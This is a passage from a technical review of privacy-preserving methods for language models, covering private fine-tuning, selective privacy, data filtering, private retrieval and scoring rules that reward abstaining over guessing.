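The most common approach separates data by source. The model is pretrained on public text in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned on confidential records with a privacy-preserving method. It can therefore learn a melting point from a chemistry paper on the web as well as an ordinary model could.

In an early test, *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training*, Kerrigan, Slack and Tuyls (2020) trained a small network on public English texts and fine-tuned it on 10,000 Reddit comments, which stood in for private data. Private training on the comments alone had produced useless models. Perplexity on other comments was 1,585 after public training, 1,473 after private fine-tuning at ε = 9.75 and 1,038 after ordinary fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning therefore achieved about a fifth of the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning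 did, and the model still could not write a coherent sentence.

Better pretrained models made the approach practical. The overview *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports only modest losses from private fine-tuning of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Researchers are still refining the method for larger open models. *DP-SelFT* (2026) notes that even small noisy changes can damage what a large model learned in pretraining, and restricts private updates to selected parts of the model.

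However, public pretraining can't supply a fact that appears only in the private records, and this is often hard to see in common tests. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, note that researchers often pretrain on ImageNet and then "privately" learn CIFAR-10, although ImageNet already contains every kind of object in CIFAR-10. They cite later work in which private fine-tuning on chest X-rays came close to non-private accuracy, as a sign that public pretraining may also help in specialised fields. But reading X-rays depends on patterns that recur across patients. When the GPT-J models described earlier learned facts about new subjects, private fine-tuning achieved only part of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

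### Personal facts in public text

This approach leaves the woman's address unprotected, because the forum post containing it is also on the web. This is Tramèr and colleagues' main objection. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. A user types his own name, and the model adds his phone number. The company has kept its promise, because the number came from the pretraining data. The company is hypothetical, but the man and his number are real, and GPT-2 memorized the number from a document he had once sent to the government.

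Other people never chose to publish what they wrote. GPT-2's training data included a log of several thousand chat messages about sensitive political and social topics, and the participants probably didn't know that anyone had recorded them.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that responsibility for the harm doesn't rest only with whoever published the information, because a model can bring it to a much wider audience. They compare this to doxing, which harms people even when it only gathers details that were already scattered across the web. Companies could explain more clearly what the guarantee covers, but people already find differential privacy hard to understand. They would also need to know which of their data counts as public, and they often can't find out.

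These answers are a good argument against calling such a model private, but a weaker one against private fine-tuning, because it still protects the company's messages and the model already contained the phone number before fine-tuning.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest pretraining on text that contains nothing sensitive or whose writers have agreed to its use. A model trained this way could still learn the melting point if the chemistry paper qualified. They also suggest pretraining with DP, as Google later did with VaultGemma, but DP again treats the melting point and the address alike.

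### Noise only for marked tokens

Selective differential privacy sorts the words within a text instead of sorting whole texts. In *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2021) define two datasets as neighbours if they differ only in the sensitive part of one record. "My ID is 123" and "My ID is 456" are neighbours, but "Hi there" and "Hello there" are not. Their algorithm is for recurrent networks, an older type of language model that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it:

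1. A program called a policy function marks each token as sensitive or not.
2. The algorithm splits each text into alternating stretches of unmarked and marked tokens.
3. For an unmarked stretch, it makes an ordinary update.
4. For a marked stretch, it clips the gradients and adds noise, as DP-SGD does.
5. It also clips the running summary after a marked stretch and adds noise to it. Otherwise the ID number could affect the next ordinary update through the summary.

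Suppose the policy function marks the birthday in the gardening club newsletter. The earlier ceiling of about 2% at ε = 2, averaged over all possible dates, still applies to the birthday. But if the same page gives a melting point that the function leaves unmarked, the guarantee doesn't limit how well the model can learn it.

Shi and colleagues tested selective DP on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and marked every digit as sensitive, which covered 2.8% of the tokens. Perplexity was 61 without privacy. At ε of about 4.9, it was 160 with selective DP and 306 with standard DP-SGD. In simulated customer-service conversations, where 18.3% of the tokens were sensitive, selective DP's advantage almost disappeared, with a perplexity of 10.4 compared with 11.8 for DP-SGD.

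But a rule that marks every digit treats the melting point and Einstein's year of birth as private, along with the ID number. To mark only the private numbers, the policy function would have to recognise what each number is about.

In *Just Fine-tune Twice*, Shi, Shea and colleagues (2022) adapted selective DP to transformers, the design behind most current language models. They first fine-tune the model without noise on text with the marked tokens masked, then fine-tune it again on the original text with DP-SGD. The table gives GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-2 for four marking rules, at ε between about 2 and 2.6.

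| What the rule marks | Share of tokens | After the masked stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, organisations, dates and places | 11.3% | 22.5 | 21.9 |
| All 18 kinds of named entity, including quantities | 16.4% | 24.3 | 22.6 |
| The above plus pronouns, subjects and objects | 34.8% | 37.9 | 25.6 |
| The above plus verbs | 45.0% | 54.3 | 27.2 |

For comparison, ordinary fine-tuning reached a perplexity of 20.5 and standard DP-SGD 27.1. Under the narrowest rule, nearly all the benefit came from the masked stage, in which the model can't learn any masked date. A model could therefore achieve the perplexity reported for that rule without learning any birthdays. Both papers measure perplexity, accuracy on standard tasks and resistance to attacks, but not whether the model can state a rare fact that the rule left unmarked.

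### When the marking misses something

If the policy function misses a secret, the model trains on it without protection. Shi and colleagues showed this in both papers by planting the sentence "My ID is 341752" ten times in the training data and making the detector ignore the number. Without extra noise, the number became easier to extract as the model's predictions improved.

The guarantee in the 2022 paper therefore requires a detector that misses nothing. The researchers checked samples by hand and estimated that their detector for all 18 kinds of entity found 96–98% of the sensitive tokens in WikiText-2. In a set of customer-service conversations, the estimate ranged from 63% to 97%. If a web-scale dataset contained a million personal details, a detector that found 97% of them would leave 30,000 unprotected. A detector that misses a secret once will probably miss every copy, so Shi and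 colleagues recommend deduplicating the data first.

They also tried adding light noise in the masked stage. Since the masking misses few secrets, a given training step is unlikely to include one, and less noise should be enough. Their calculation assumes that every batch contains the same number of missed secrets, which is seldom true, so the resulting ε is an estimate and not a proven limit. The noise kept the planted number hard to extract, but it raised perplexity under the 18-entity rule from 22.6 to 25.2, which cancelled more than half of the advantage over standard DP-SGD.

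Selective methods also make ε harder to interpret. A selective ε of 2 limits what a model can reveal about the marked tokens, but not about the rest of the record. The 2021 paper compares selective and standard values directly, but the 2022 paper rightly says they are not comparable. The same caution applies to *SA-ADP* (2025), which scales the noise to each token's sensitivity and reports an ε about 75% lower than with DP-SGD, at about 99% of the usefulness of a non-private model.

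*Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* (Yu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary differential privacy guarantee for whole records. Within each record, sensitive tokens count fully towards the gradient and most others count about a fifth as much. The algorithm then clips the record's whole gradient and adds noise as usual. It runs for only a few epochs after ordinary fine-tuning, to disrupt secrets the model has already memorized. The paper reports about 90% less training time than standard private fine-tuning.

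Adding noise later in training can make secrets harder to extract, but it can't provide a privacy guarantee for the whole process if the earlier fine-tuning used the original records without differential privacy. Yu and colleagues also describe a version that masks the sensitive tokens in the first stage, but its protection depends on the detector finding them all.

### Filtering personal information

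A developer can also delete or mask personal information before training and then train without adding noise. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) recommend aggressive filtering. They tested Pythia, a family of open models, on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from its training data. Given the text that preceded each one, the version with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and even the smallest version reproduced 2.7%.

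Email addresses and phone numbers have recognisable formats, so a filter can remove many of them without removing facts such as melting points. Birthdays are harder, because a filter that deletes every date also deletes the dates of battles and famous people's births. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) deliberately goes much further, replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders throughout pretraining so that the model can't connect facts with names. This would keep the model from learning Einstein's birthday as well as the bookkeeper's. The aim is a model that relies on documents supplied with the question instead of its own memory.

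### The privacy onion effect

Another way to lose fewer harmless facts would be to identify and remove only the records a model exposes most. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this on image classifiers in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They used a membership inference attack, which predicts whether a particular example was in the training data. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and measured each image's exposure by how often the attack was right about it.

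At a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, the attack identified 1.5% of the training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 least exposed ones. The researchers then removed the 5,000 most exposed images and trained new models on the rest. The rate for the remaining images rose from 0.1% to 0.6% because images that had seemed safe were now exposed. An image's exposure therefore depends on which other images are in the training set.

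Removing 5,000 random images had no such effect, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. The effect also persisted after the researchers removed duplicates. It seems to arise among small groups of similar images. Suppose the data contains two odd photographs of the same kind of bird. The model can learn to recognize either one from the other, so an attacker has trouble telling whether a particular one was in the training data. Once the more exposed photograph is gone, the model has to memorize the other. In a test on ten images that had become much more exposed, removing 25 well-chosen images for each produced more than half the increase caused by removing all 5,000.

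Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found the same effect in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text with real email addresses inserted, each appearing exactly once. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts, removed every address it produced from the data and fine-tuned the original model again. The new model produced addresses that the first had not. After four rounds, the same prompts produced no more addresses, although other prompts might have. The newly exposed addresses had been close to extraction from the start, since they were easier for the first model to predict than those that were never revealed.

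Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Retraining without removing anything exposed fewer, so chance differences between training runs can't explain the result.

Later training can also make personal facts easier to extract. Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases in which an address became extractable only after the model had trained on more text. When they removed text containing similar names and repeated that training, only ten of the addresses became extractable. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that further training on factual questions with no personal information made previously memorized email addresses easier to extract. This happened in three models with between 8 and 671 billion parameters.

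A developer therefore can't safely protect only the records that look risky in a test. Whether an attacker can extract the woman's address depends on the other records and on later training as well as on the forum post. Removing addresses would avoid the problem for every address the filter finds. Standard DP also avoids it, because its guarantee holds whatever else is in the dataset, but it does so by protecting the melting point as strictly as the address.

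### Private from whom?

Even a perfect detector would need a definition of what is private. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that whether a fact is private depends on who shares it, with whom and for what purpose. In their main example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce. Bob asks her what she will do about custody of the children, and later tells Charlie about the divorce. Deleting Alice's messages would still leave the secret in Bob's. His question about custody contains no name, date or number, yet it reveals nearly as much as her message.

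Marking more words doesn't solve this. The third rule in the table above reduces Bob's question to little more than "are going to do about", which hides the divorce but would also destroy most sentences that state harmless facts. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) compares masking fixed categories with a subtler method, rewriting a text to remove details that are distinctive in context. But removing those details may also remove what makes a rare fact worth learning.

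A program also cannot use the number of copies of a fact to determine that it is no longer secret. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for a year before publication. A private program needs about a dozen records that mention a fact to publish it at ε = 2. A dataset of the journalists' emails would have contained far more records that mentioned the leak while it was still secret.

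A token label is fixed before training and applies to everyone who later uses the model. The bookkeeper may be happy for club members to know the birthday but not strangers, so neither "sensitive" nor "not sensitive" is the right label. Brown and colleagues recommend training shared models only on text that people meant for the general public, and adapting a copy on each user's device with that user's data. A club member's copy could then learn the birthday from the newsletter in the member's inbox, without the birthday entering the shared model's training data.

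## Can retrieval supply the rare facts that private training leaves out?

A model doesn't have to remember the bookkeeper's birthday if it can look it up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a store of documents each time a user asks a question and adds the most relevant passages to the model's prompt. A single copy of the newsletter can then be enough, because the model only has to read the date from the prompt. The store's owner can also correct, delete or restrict access to the page without retraining the model.

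This store needs its own protection because the guarantee from private training covers the training records but not the text in a prompt. In a test reported in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD at ε values of 2, 4 and 8, then gave it 1,500 new texts. At every setting, they matched the model's internal activations to the right text every time.

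### Finding the right page

Kandpal and colleagues tested retrieval on Natural Questions with the GPT-Neo family of models. They first gave each model the 300 words of Wikipedia text around the answer, with no search involved. Accuracy rose most on rare facts, and models did better on them than on common ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. The researchers then used BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, to retrieve three paragraphs. The models again improved at every level of rarity, and most on rare facts, although BM25 found the answer slightly less often when the fact was rare. Mallen and colleagues, who estimated how common a fact was from its subject's popularity on Wikipedia, independently found that retrieval helps with rare knowledge.

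Mallen and colleagues also created PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to compare search methods in *RPDR*. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method returned the answer in its top ten passages. All of the methods except BM25 are dense retrievers, which turn the question and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pick the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

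| Search method | Rare subjects | Less common subjects | Common subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6 | 46.2 | 53.8 |
| Contriever | 52.3 | 53.3 | 80.0 |
| NV-Embed | 55.0 | 63.5 | 89.9 |
| RPDR | 74.5 | 76.8 | 81.3 |

NV-Embed, a large modern retriever, finds the answer for about 90% of questions about common subjects but only 55% of those about rare ones. BM25 does better on rare subjects because it matches the exact words of a name, even one it has never been trained on. A dense retriever like NV-Embed matches names by learned meaning and can confuse Pope John XIX with Pope John X.

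RPDR is a version of Contriever trained further on 22,000 generated questions about obscure subjects. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that a second model could reconstruct from their embeddings, expecting these to be easier to learn from. This training raised the success rate on rare subjects to 74.5%. On a second benchmark, EntityQuestions, RPDR reached 54.6%, compared with 48.3% for BM25. Even the best method missed about a quarter of the answers about rare subjects on the first benchmark and nearly half on the second. These figures probably overstate success, since a passage counts as a success if it contains the answer's wording, even by coincidence.

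Some subjects are hard to find with almost any query. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) took a large random sample of Wikipedia subjects and searched for each one using related subjects as queries. A search for Romanesque architecture, for example, should bring up a particular Romanesque church. The retriever Contriever ranked the right subject among the top 50 of 800 candidates only about 11% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The researchers could partly predict the failures from a subject's embedding before running any search. Adding background text about the subjects at risk improved search results on three benchmarks by a few points. But a query about architecture is much vaguer than a question about a named person's birthday, so the 11% figure is weak evidence of how often retrieval fails on factual questions.

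*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates three kinds of failure: the search misses the right document, the passage with the answer doesn't make it into the prompt, or the model has the passage but still answers wrongly. Retrieving more text reduces the number of missed documents, but it can increase wrong answers even when the prompt includes the right passage, because the prompt also contains more irrelevant material.

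A small document store is much easier to search. The benchmarks above require searching all of Wikipedia, while a gardening club may have a few hundred newsletters.

### Training a model to look facts up

Ordinary retrieval adds a search to a model that has already memorized whatever it could. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, instead discouraged the model from memorizing specific facts in the first place. Their models, called LMLMs (other versions of the name expand the first letter as "Limited"), learn in three stages:

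1. **Annotation.** GPT-4o marks the facts in 1,000 documents. Each fact has a subject, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769. After a filter removes poor examples, a smaller model learns from the rest and annotates the full training text, about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. The facts go into a database of 54.6 million entries.
2. **Training.** The annotated text contains a database call, with the returned value, just before each fact. The training objective ignores the returned value, so the model gets no reward for predicting it. It does get rewarded for writing the right call and for using the value in the sentence that follows.
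3. **Generation.** When the model reaches a point where it needs a fact, it writes a call. The program finds the closest matching entry, adds its value to the text, and the model continues. If no entry is similar enough, the program rejects the match.

The researchers compared each LMLM with an ordinary model of the same design and size, trained on the same text. They used FactScore to measure the factual accuracy of short biographies and T-REx to test whether a model could supply the missing word in a factual statement. All scores are percentages.

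| Parameters (design) | FactScore, ordinary | FactScore, LMLM | T-REx, ordinary | T-REx, LMLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million (GPT-2) | 10.7 | 20.6 | 41.2 | 54.6 |
| 176 million (Llama 2) | 10.1 | 30.6 | 46.3 | 54.1 |
| 355 million (GPT-2) | 14.4 | 23.9 | 44.9 | 58.7 |
| 382 million (Llama 2) | 14.0 | 31.9 | 52.0 | 58.1 |

The largest LMLM, with 382 million parameters, came close to Llama 2 7B, which has about 18 times as many and scored 34.0 on FactScore and 60.5 on T-REx. That comparison favours the LMLM because its database comes from Wikipedia, the usual source for checking such biographies. The comparison with ordinary models of the same size is fairer, and it also shows large gains. With the database switched off, the LMLM fell to 12.8 on FactScore and 38.5 on T-REx, so it had stored less in its parameters than the ordinary model of the same size. It had still stored something,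 or could guess many of the missing words.

The model with ordinary retrieval scored higher than the LMLM on T-REx (75.8 to 58.7) but lower on FactScore (20.1 to 23.9). It seems to have been OpenAI's own GPT-2, which had different training data, so the gaps in scores may partly reflect that difference.

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. They adapted a one-billion-parameter Llama model to use a database, then deleted the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never trained on the deleted facts. Deleting the entries did not harm the model's other abilities, whereas NPO, a leading method for removing facts from a model's parameters, reduced them. This result does not prove that nothing remains, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some facts stay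 in the parameters.

One newsletter is enough to put the bookkeeper's birthday in an LMLM's database, and a single deletion removes it. But this is not differential privacy. If the annotation program misses the date, the model trains on it in the ordinary way. Selective privacy methods have the same weakness.

### Can a privately trained model read what it finds?

A developer might combine a model like VaultGemma, whose parameters reveal little about any one training record, with a searchable document store that supplies the facts the model lacks. This works only if the model can still use retrieved text after private training. In principle it should, because millions of training documents contain examples of skills such as copying a date from a passage, and differential privacy permits learning patterns that common.

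Nobody seems to have tested directly whether retrieval can supply these facts. The closest evidence comes from BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. VaultGemma did no better on it than a program that always answers "yes". This is a bad sign for retrieval, although a yes-or-no question can require more reasoning than finding a date in a passage.

*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) compares ordinary and private fine-tuning on a medical dataset. On PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about medical research abstracts, GPT-2 scored 48.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 32.4% with DP-SGD, no better than guessing. If the test included the abstracts, as it usually does, the private model had become worse at using them. For Qwen3 0.6B, a small newer model, the score fell by 17% in relative terms.

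The flatter predictions that Ramesh and colleagues measured in private models could also make copying less reliable, since a model copying a date from a retrieved passage must give that date nearly all its probability. A more basic limitation is that VaultGemma was trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, which three 300-word passages would exceed.

A fair test would give VaultGemma and Gemma 2 2B the same short passages about invented people and ask for those people's birthdays. Neither model could have memorised the answers, so any difference would come from how well they read the passages, though Gemma 2's larger size could explain part of it. Many organisations can avoid private training by using an ordinary model trained on public text and keeping their confidential records only in the retrieval store.

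### What the store gives away

An unprotected retrieval store can leak badly. Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, built one from artificial medical records containing patients' names and invented diseases. They asked three models 1,000 ordinary questions about symptoms, and the answers revealed a patient's full name 4, 12 and 22 times. When they asked "Who is the patient diagnosed with" each of 100 diseases, the models each revealed between 81 and 90 names.

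A retrieval system can reveal whether a particular document is in its store, even without naming anyone. In *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024) attacked a store of conversations between patients and doctors. They sent the system a patient's question and measured how closely its answer resembled the real doctor's. A close match suggested that the conversation was in the store.

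In *From One Query to Many*, a survey of private retrieval, Zhang (2026) reports that this attack and a later one scored 0.61–0.66 on unprotected systems, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With DP at ε = 10, they scored 0.45–0.53. Zhang warns against reading too much into either result. Both papers describe the test documents from outside the store as "out-of-distribution", and an attack can tell these from the stored documents by content alone unless the two groups are alike in kind. The guarantee at ε = 10 also allows scores up to 0.99995, so the low scores with DP are evidence only about these systems on these data.

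### Combining many documents with noise

Koga and colleagues protect the store by taking a vote among documents:

1. The search finds the 30 to 50 most relevant documents.
2. The program gives each document to a separate copy of the model, together with the question.
3. Each copy votes for the next token of the answer.
4. The program picks a popular token using random noise, adds it to the answer and repeats the process.

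Each document affects only one vote, so removing it changes the count very little. But every token uses part of the privacy budget. When asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, the program produced "The Great Gatsby is a" and ran out of budget before it reached "novel".

An improved version first runs a noisy check of whether at least about half the copies agree with what the model would write without any documents. If they do, it uses that token without using any more of the privacy budget. Words such as "The Great Gatsby is a" then use almost none of the budget, which leaves it for "novel". With a 1.3-billion-parameter model and the best settings, this version answered 48% of TriviaQA questions correctly at ε = 5, 57% at ε = 10 and 61% at ε = 40. Across models and datasets, it usually needed an ε of at least 10 to beat the same model without retrieval.

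These scores exclude rare facts because Koga and colleagues dropped every question with fewer than 20 relevant documents, expecting private methods to fail on those questions. If only one newsletter mentioned the bookkeeper's birthday, the date would get one vote out of 50.

Grislain (2024), in *RAG with Differential Privacy*, replaces the vote with a sum. For each document, the model scores every possible next token. The program limits how much any one document can affect these scores, adds them to scores based on public text, and draws the next token at random, favouring high totals. It also uses noise to set how relevant a document must be to take part. In a store of about 5,000 artificial medical records, at ε of about 5, accuracy became reasonable only when at least 100 documents contained similar information. The δ was 0.001, which is loose for a store of that size because, in the worst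 case, it would allow five records on average to be fully exposed.

In *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Flemings and colleagues (2026) use the privacy budget on keywords instead of whole sentences. Their program generates one answer per document, privately selects the words that appear most often across the answers, and writes a final answer using only those words. According to Zhang, this outperforms a model without retrieval once ε reaches about 2. The method still depends on many documents leading to the same words.

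### The cost of the next question

These values of ε apply to a single answer. The standard rule for adding up privacy losses gives 100 answers at ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001 a combined ε of 1,000 and δ of 0.01. Zhang shows that more careful accounting hardly helps when each answer has such a large ε.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, give each document its own privacy budget. A question uses some of a document's budget only if it is close enough to the document's subject, and the program stops using the document once its budget is gone. This let them answer 100 unrelated questions, and 400 related ones, at a total ε of about 10. However, documents relevant to many questions soon become unavailable. In the main experiments, each document could contribute to only one answer. By Zhang's calculation, a document relevant to 1% of questions then has an even chance of remaining available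 for about 70 questions, and one relevant to 25% has an even chance of remaining available for fewer than three.

Mori and colleagues' program groups similar documents by keyword, has a model rephrase each group using a noisy combination of its documents, and stores the resulting artificial text. Privacy loss occurs only while this text is being created, so any number of questions can then use it without further loss. The table compares this method with Grislain's on the invented diseases, using a 3.8-billion-parameter model. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

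| Documents naming the disease | Grislain's method, ε = 10 per question | Artificial store, ε = 10 in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 30–60 | 13.7 | 25.8 |
| 60–90 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 90–120 | 62.6 | 72.4 |
| 120–150 | 81.2 | 75.9 |
| Over 150 | 75.1 | 79.1 |

Ordinary retrieval answered 87% of all questions correctly. Both private methods did well on common diseases but failed almost completely on those with 30 or fewer documents.

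### One document is still one record

Mori and colleagues call this failure on rare diseases an inherent property of private retrieval. They are largely right about facts that appear in a single document, because the copy-count inequality sets the same limit whether a program trains on the records or searches them. At ε = 2, a system with one newsletter in its store can therefore give the bookkeeper's correct birthday at most 2% of the time.

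At the looser settings in these experiments, the limit depends on how hard the fact is to guess. With ε = 10, one newsletter would be enough for the birthday. For a nine-digit account number in one document, the chance of producing it is still capped at about 0.01% when δ = 0.0001. An invented disease name is at least as hard to guess as the account number.

But the definition doesn't explain a failure with 30 documents. At ε = 10 and δ = 0.001, the settings Mori and colleagues used, it places almost no limit on revealing a fact that appears in two documents. The stability-based histogram, the counting program described earlier, would publish a disease name found in two records about 99% of the time. However, it would publish only a list of names, whereas the retrieval systems had to match symptoms to a disease and write sentences, which spread the privacy budget over many tokens. Better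 methods could therefore make private retrieval work with far fewer documents, but not with a single document at a strict ε.

Privacy protection can already reduce output quality very little when the useful information is a pattern shared across examples. In *Differentially Private In-context Learning via Sampling Few-shot Mixed with Zero-shot Outputs*, Flemings, Gan and colleagues (2025) put private examples of summarised conversations into a model's prompt to show it how to write summaries. Any of the examples would have taught much the same thing. At ε = 2, a standard measure of summary quality was only 0.3% lower than when the examples were used without protection.

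A private system also can't show its source, so users would have to accept the answer without being able to check it. If the system displays the newsletter, the user learns that the newsletter is in the store. As Zhang points out, differential privacy allows this with probability at most δ, whatever the value of ε.

### Deciding who may read the record

Differential privacy gives every user the same protected answer. Many organisations don't need that, because they already have rules about who may read which record.

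Suppose the bookkeeper goes into hospital, and a single old record notes a dangerous reaction to one of the 500 drugs the hospital uses. The doctor asks the hospital's system which drug it was. If the answer must satisfy differential privacy at ε = 2, and the system would guess evenly among the 500 drugs without that record, it can name the right drug at most 1.5% of the time. The doctor will almost always get either no useful answer or a wrong one that could do harm.

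With access control, the system first checks which records the doctor may read, then searches only those. It finds the record, names the drug and can show the original note. When a billing clerk asks the same question, the search leaves that record out, so the answer is the same as if the record didn't exist. This protects the record from the clerk as strongly as differential privacy at ε = 0 would, but gives it no protection from the doctor, as the hospital intends.

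This holds only if the system checks the user's permissions before it searches. If it retrieves the record for everyone and tells the model to keep it secret, clever questions may still get the model to reveal it. The record must also not reach the clerk by other routes, such as saved answers to the doctor's questions, a shared conversation history or a model fine-tuned on the same records without privacy protection. The permissions must be correct too, and they can't stop the doctor from repeating what the record says.

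A public store is the simplest case because everyone may read everything in it. Retrieval can give any user the melting point of an obscure compound from the only paper that reports it. It can also give them a woman's home address from a public forum post, so the store's owner still has to decide what to include. If someone asks for the post to be removed, deleting it from the store keeps the address out of answers from the next question on, unless the model memorized it in training.

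Private retrieval is still useful for people who may not read individual records but have a legitimate interest in what many of them show. A researcher at another hospital might ask which drugs most often cause such reactions. Hundreds of records can support that answer, and no single patient needs to affect it much. But the hospital would have to apply the privacy guarantee per patient rather than per document. If one patient has 20 records, a guarantee of ε = 10 per document may weaken to ε = 200 for that patient.

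## Can a privately trained model abstain when it does not know?

If a hospital's system can't use the one record that names a dangerous drug, saying "I don't know" is far safer than naming the wrong drug. Abstention can make a privately trained model more reliable, but it can't supply the missing fact. It also lowers a model's score on most tests developers use.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with no information about the bookkeeper's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average by naming a date, and zero by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any question scored this way, the best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

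A review of ten influential benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a fair reply with some false statements may get more points than an admission of ignorance.

Such scores can hide large differences in reliability. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

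### Confidence targets

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question, together with this scoring rule:

- A right answer earns 1 point.
- "I don't know" earns 0 points.
- A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

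p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model with accurate confidence gains by answering only when that confidence exceeds the target. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.6 points on average at t = 0.5 and loses one point at t = 0.9. A random guess at a birthday loses about one point at t = 0.5 and nine at t = 0.9.

Some school and university entrance exams have long used similar penalties. The new element is that the model is given the penalty before it answers. Without a stated penalty, a model that abstains often and one that rarely abstains can each score best under some rule, and developers may disagree about which rule to use. But people seldom state a confidence target when they ask a chatbot a question, so good results on such tests don't guarantee sensible abstention in ordinary use.

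### Tests with stated penalties

The earlier SimpleQA results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 came from questions that mentioned no scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues, in the same 2026 paper, also tried a simple way to reduce false answers from these models and two others. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. The table shows percentages of all questions. The percentages of wrong answers were calculated from the reported scores and may be off by a point.

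| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

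The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. At t = 0.5, where the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, stating the rule alone raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the check raised them to 0.30 and 0.26. When the instructions said that wrong answers carried no penalty, the model used its second answer to choose the better of the two instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose by one or two points. With the rule stated, the check improved scores at every penalty.

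At t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

A rerun of the comparison between small models suggests that a model can still decline mostly the questions it would get wrong. When given no rule about when to answer, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. When told to make its best guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer.

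### Models in late 2026

Newer models do much better on tests that penalise wrong answers. The index for one such test, AA-Omniscience, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, like the rule at t = 0.5. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. About a year later, the company listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, so its index of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong, as a share of all questions.

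Companies and news reports often quote a hallucination rate instead. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) reported in November that benchmarks also ranked the model least likely to hallucinate. Such rates depend heavily on how the developer runs the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%.

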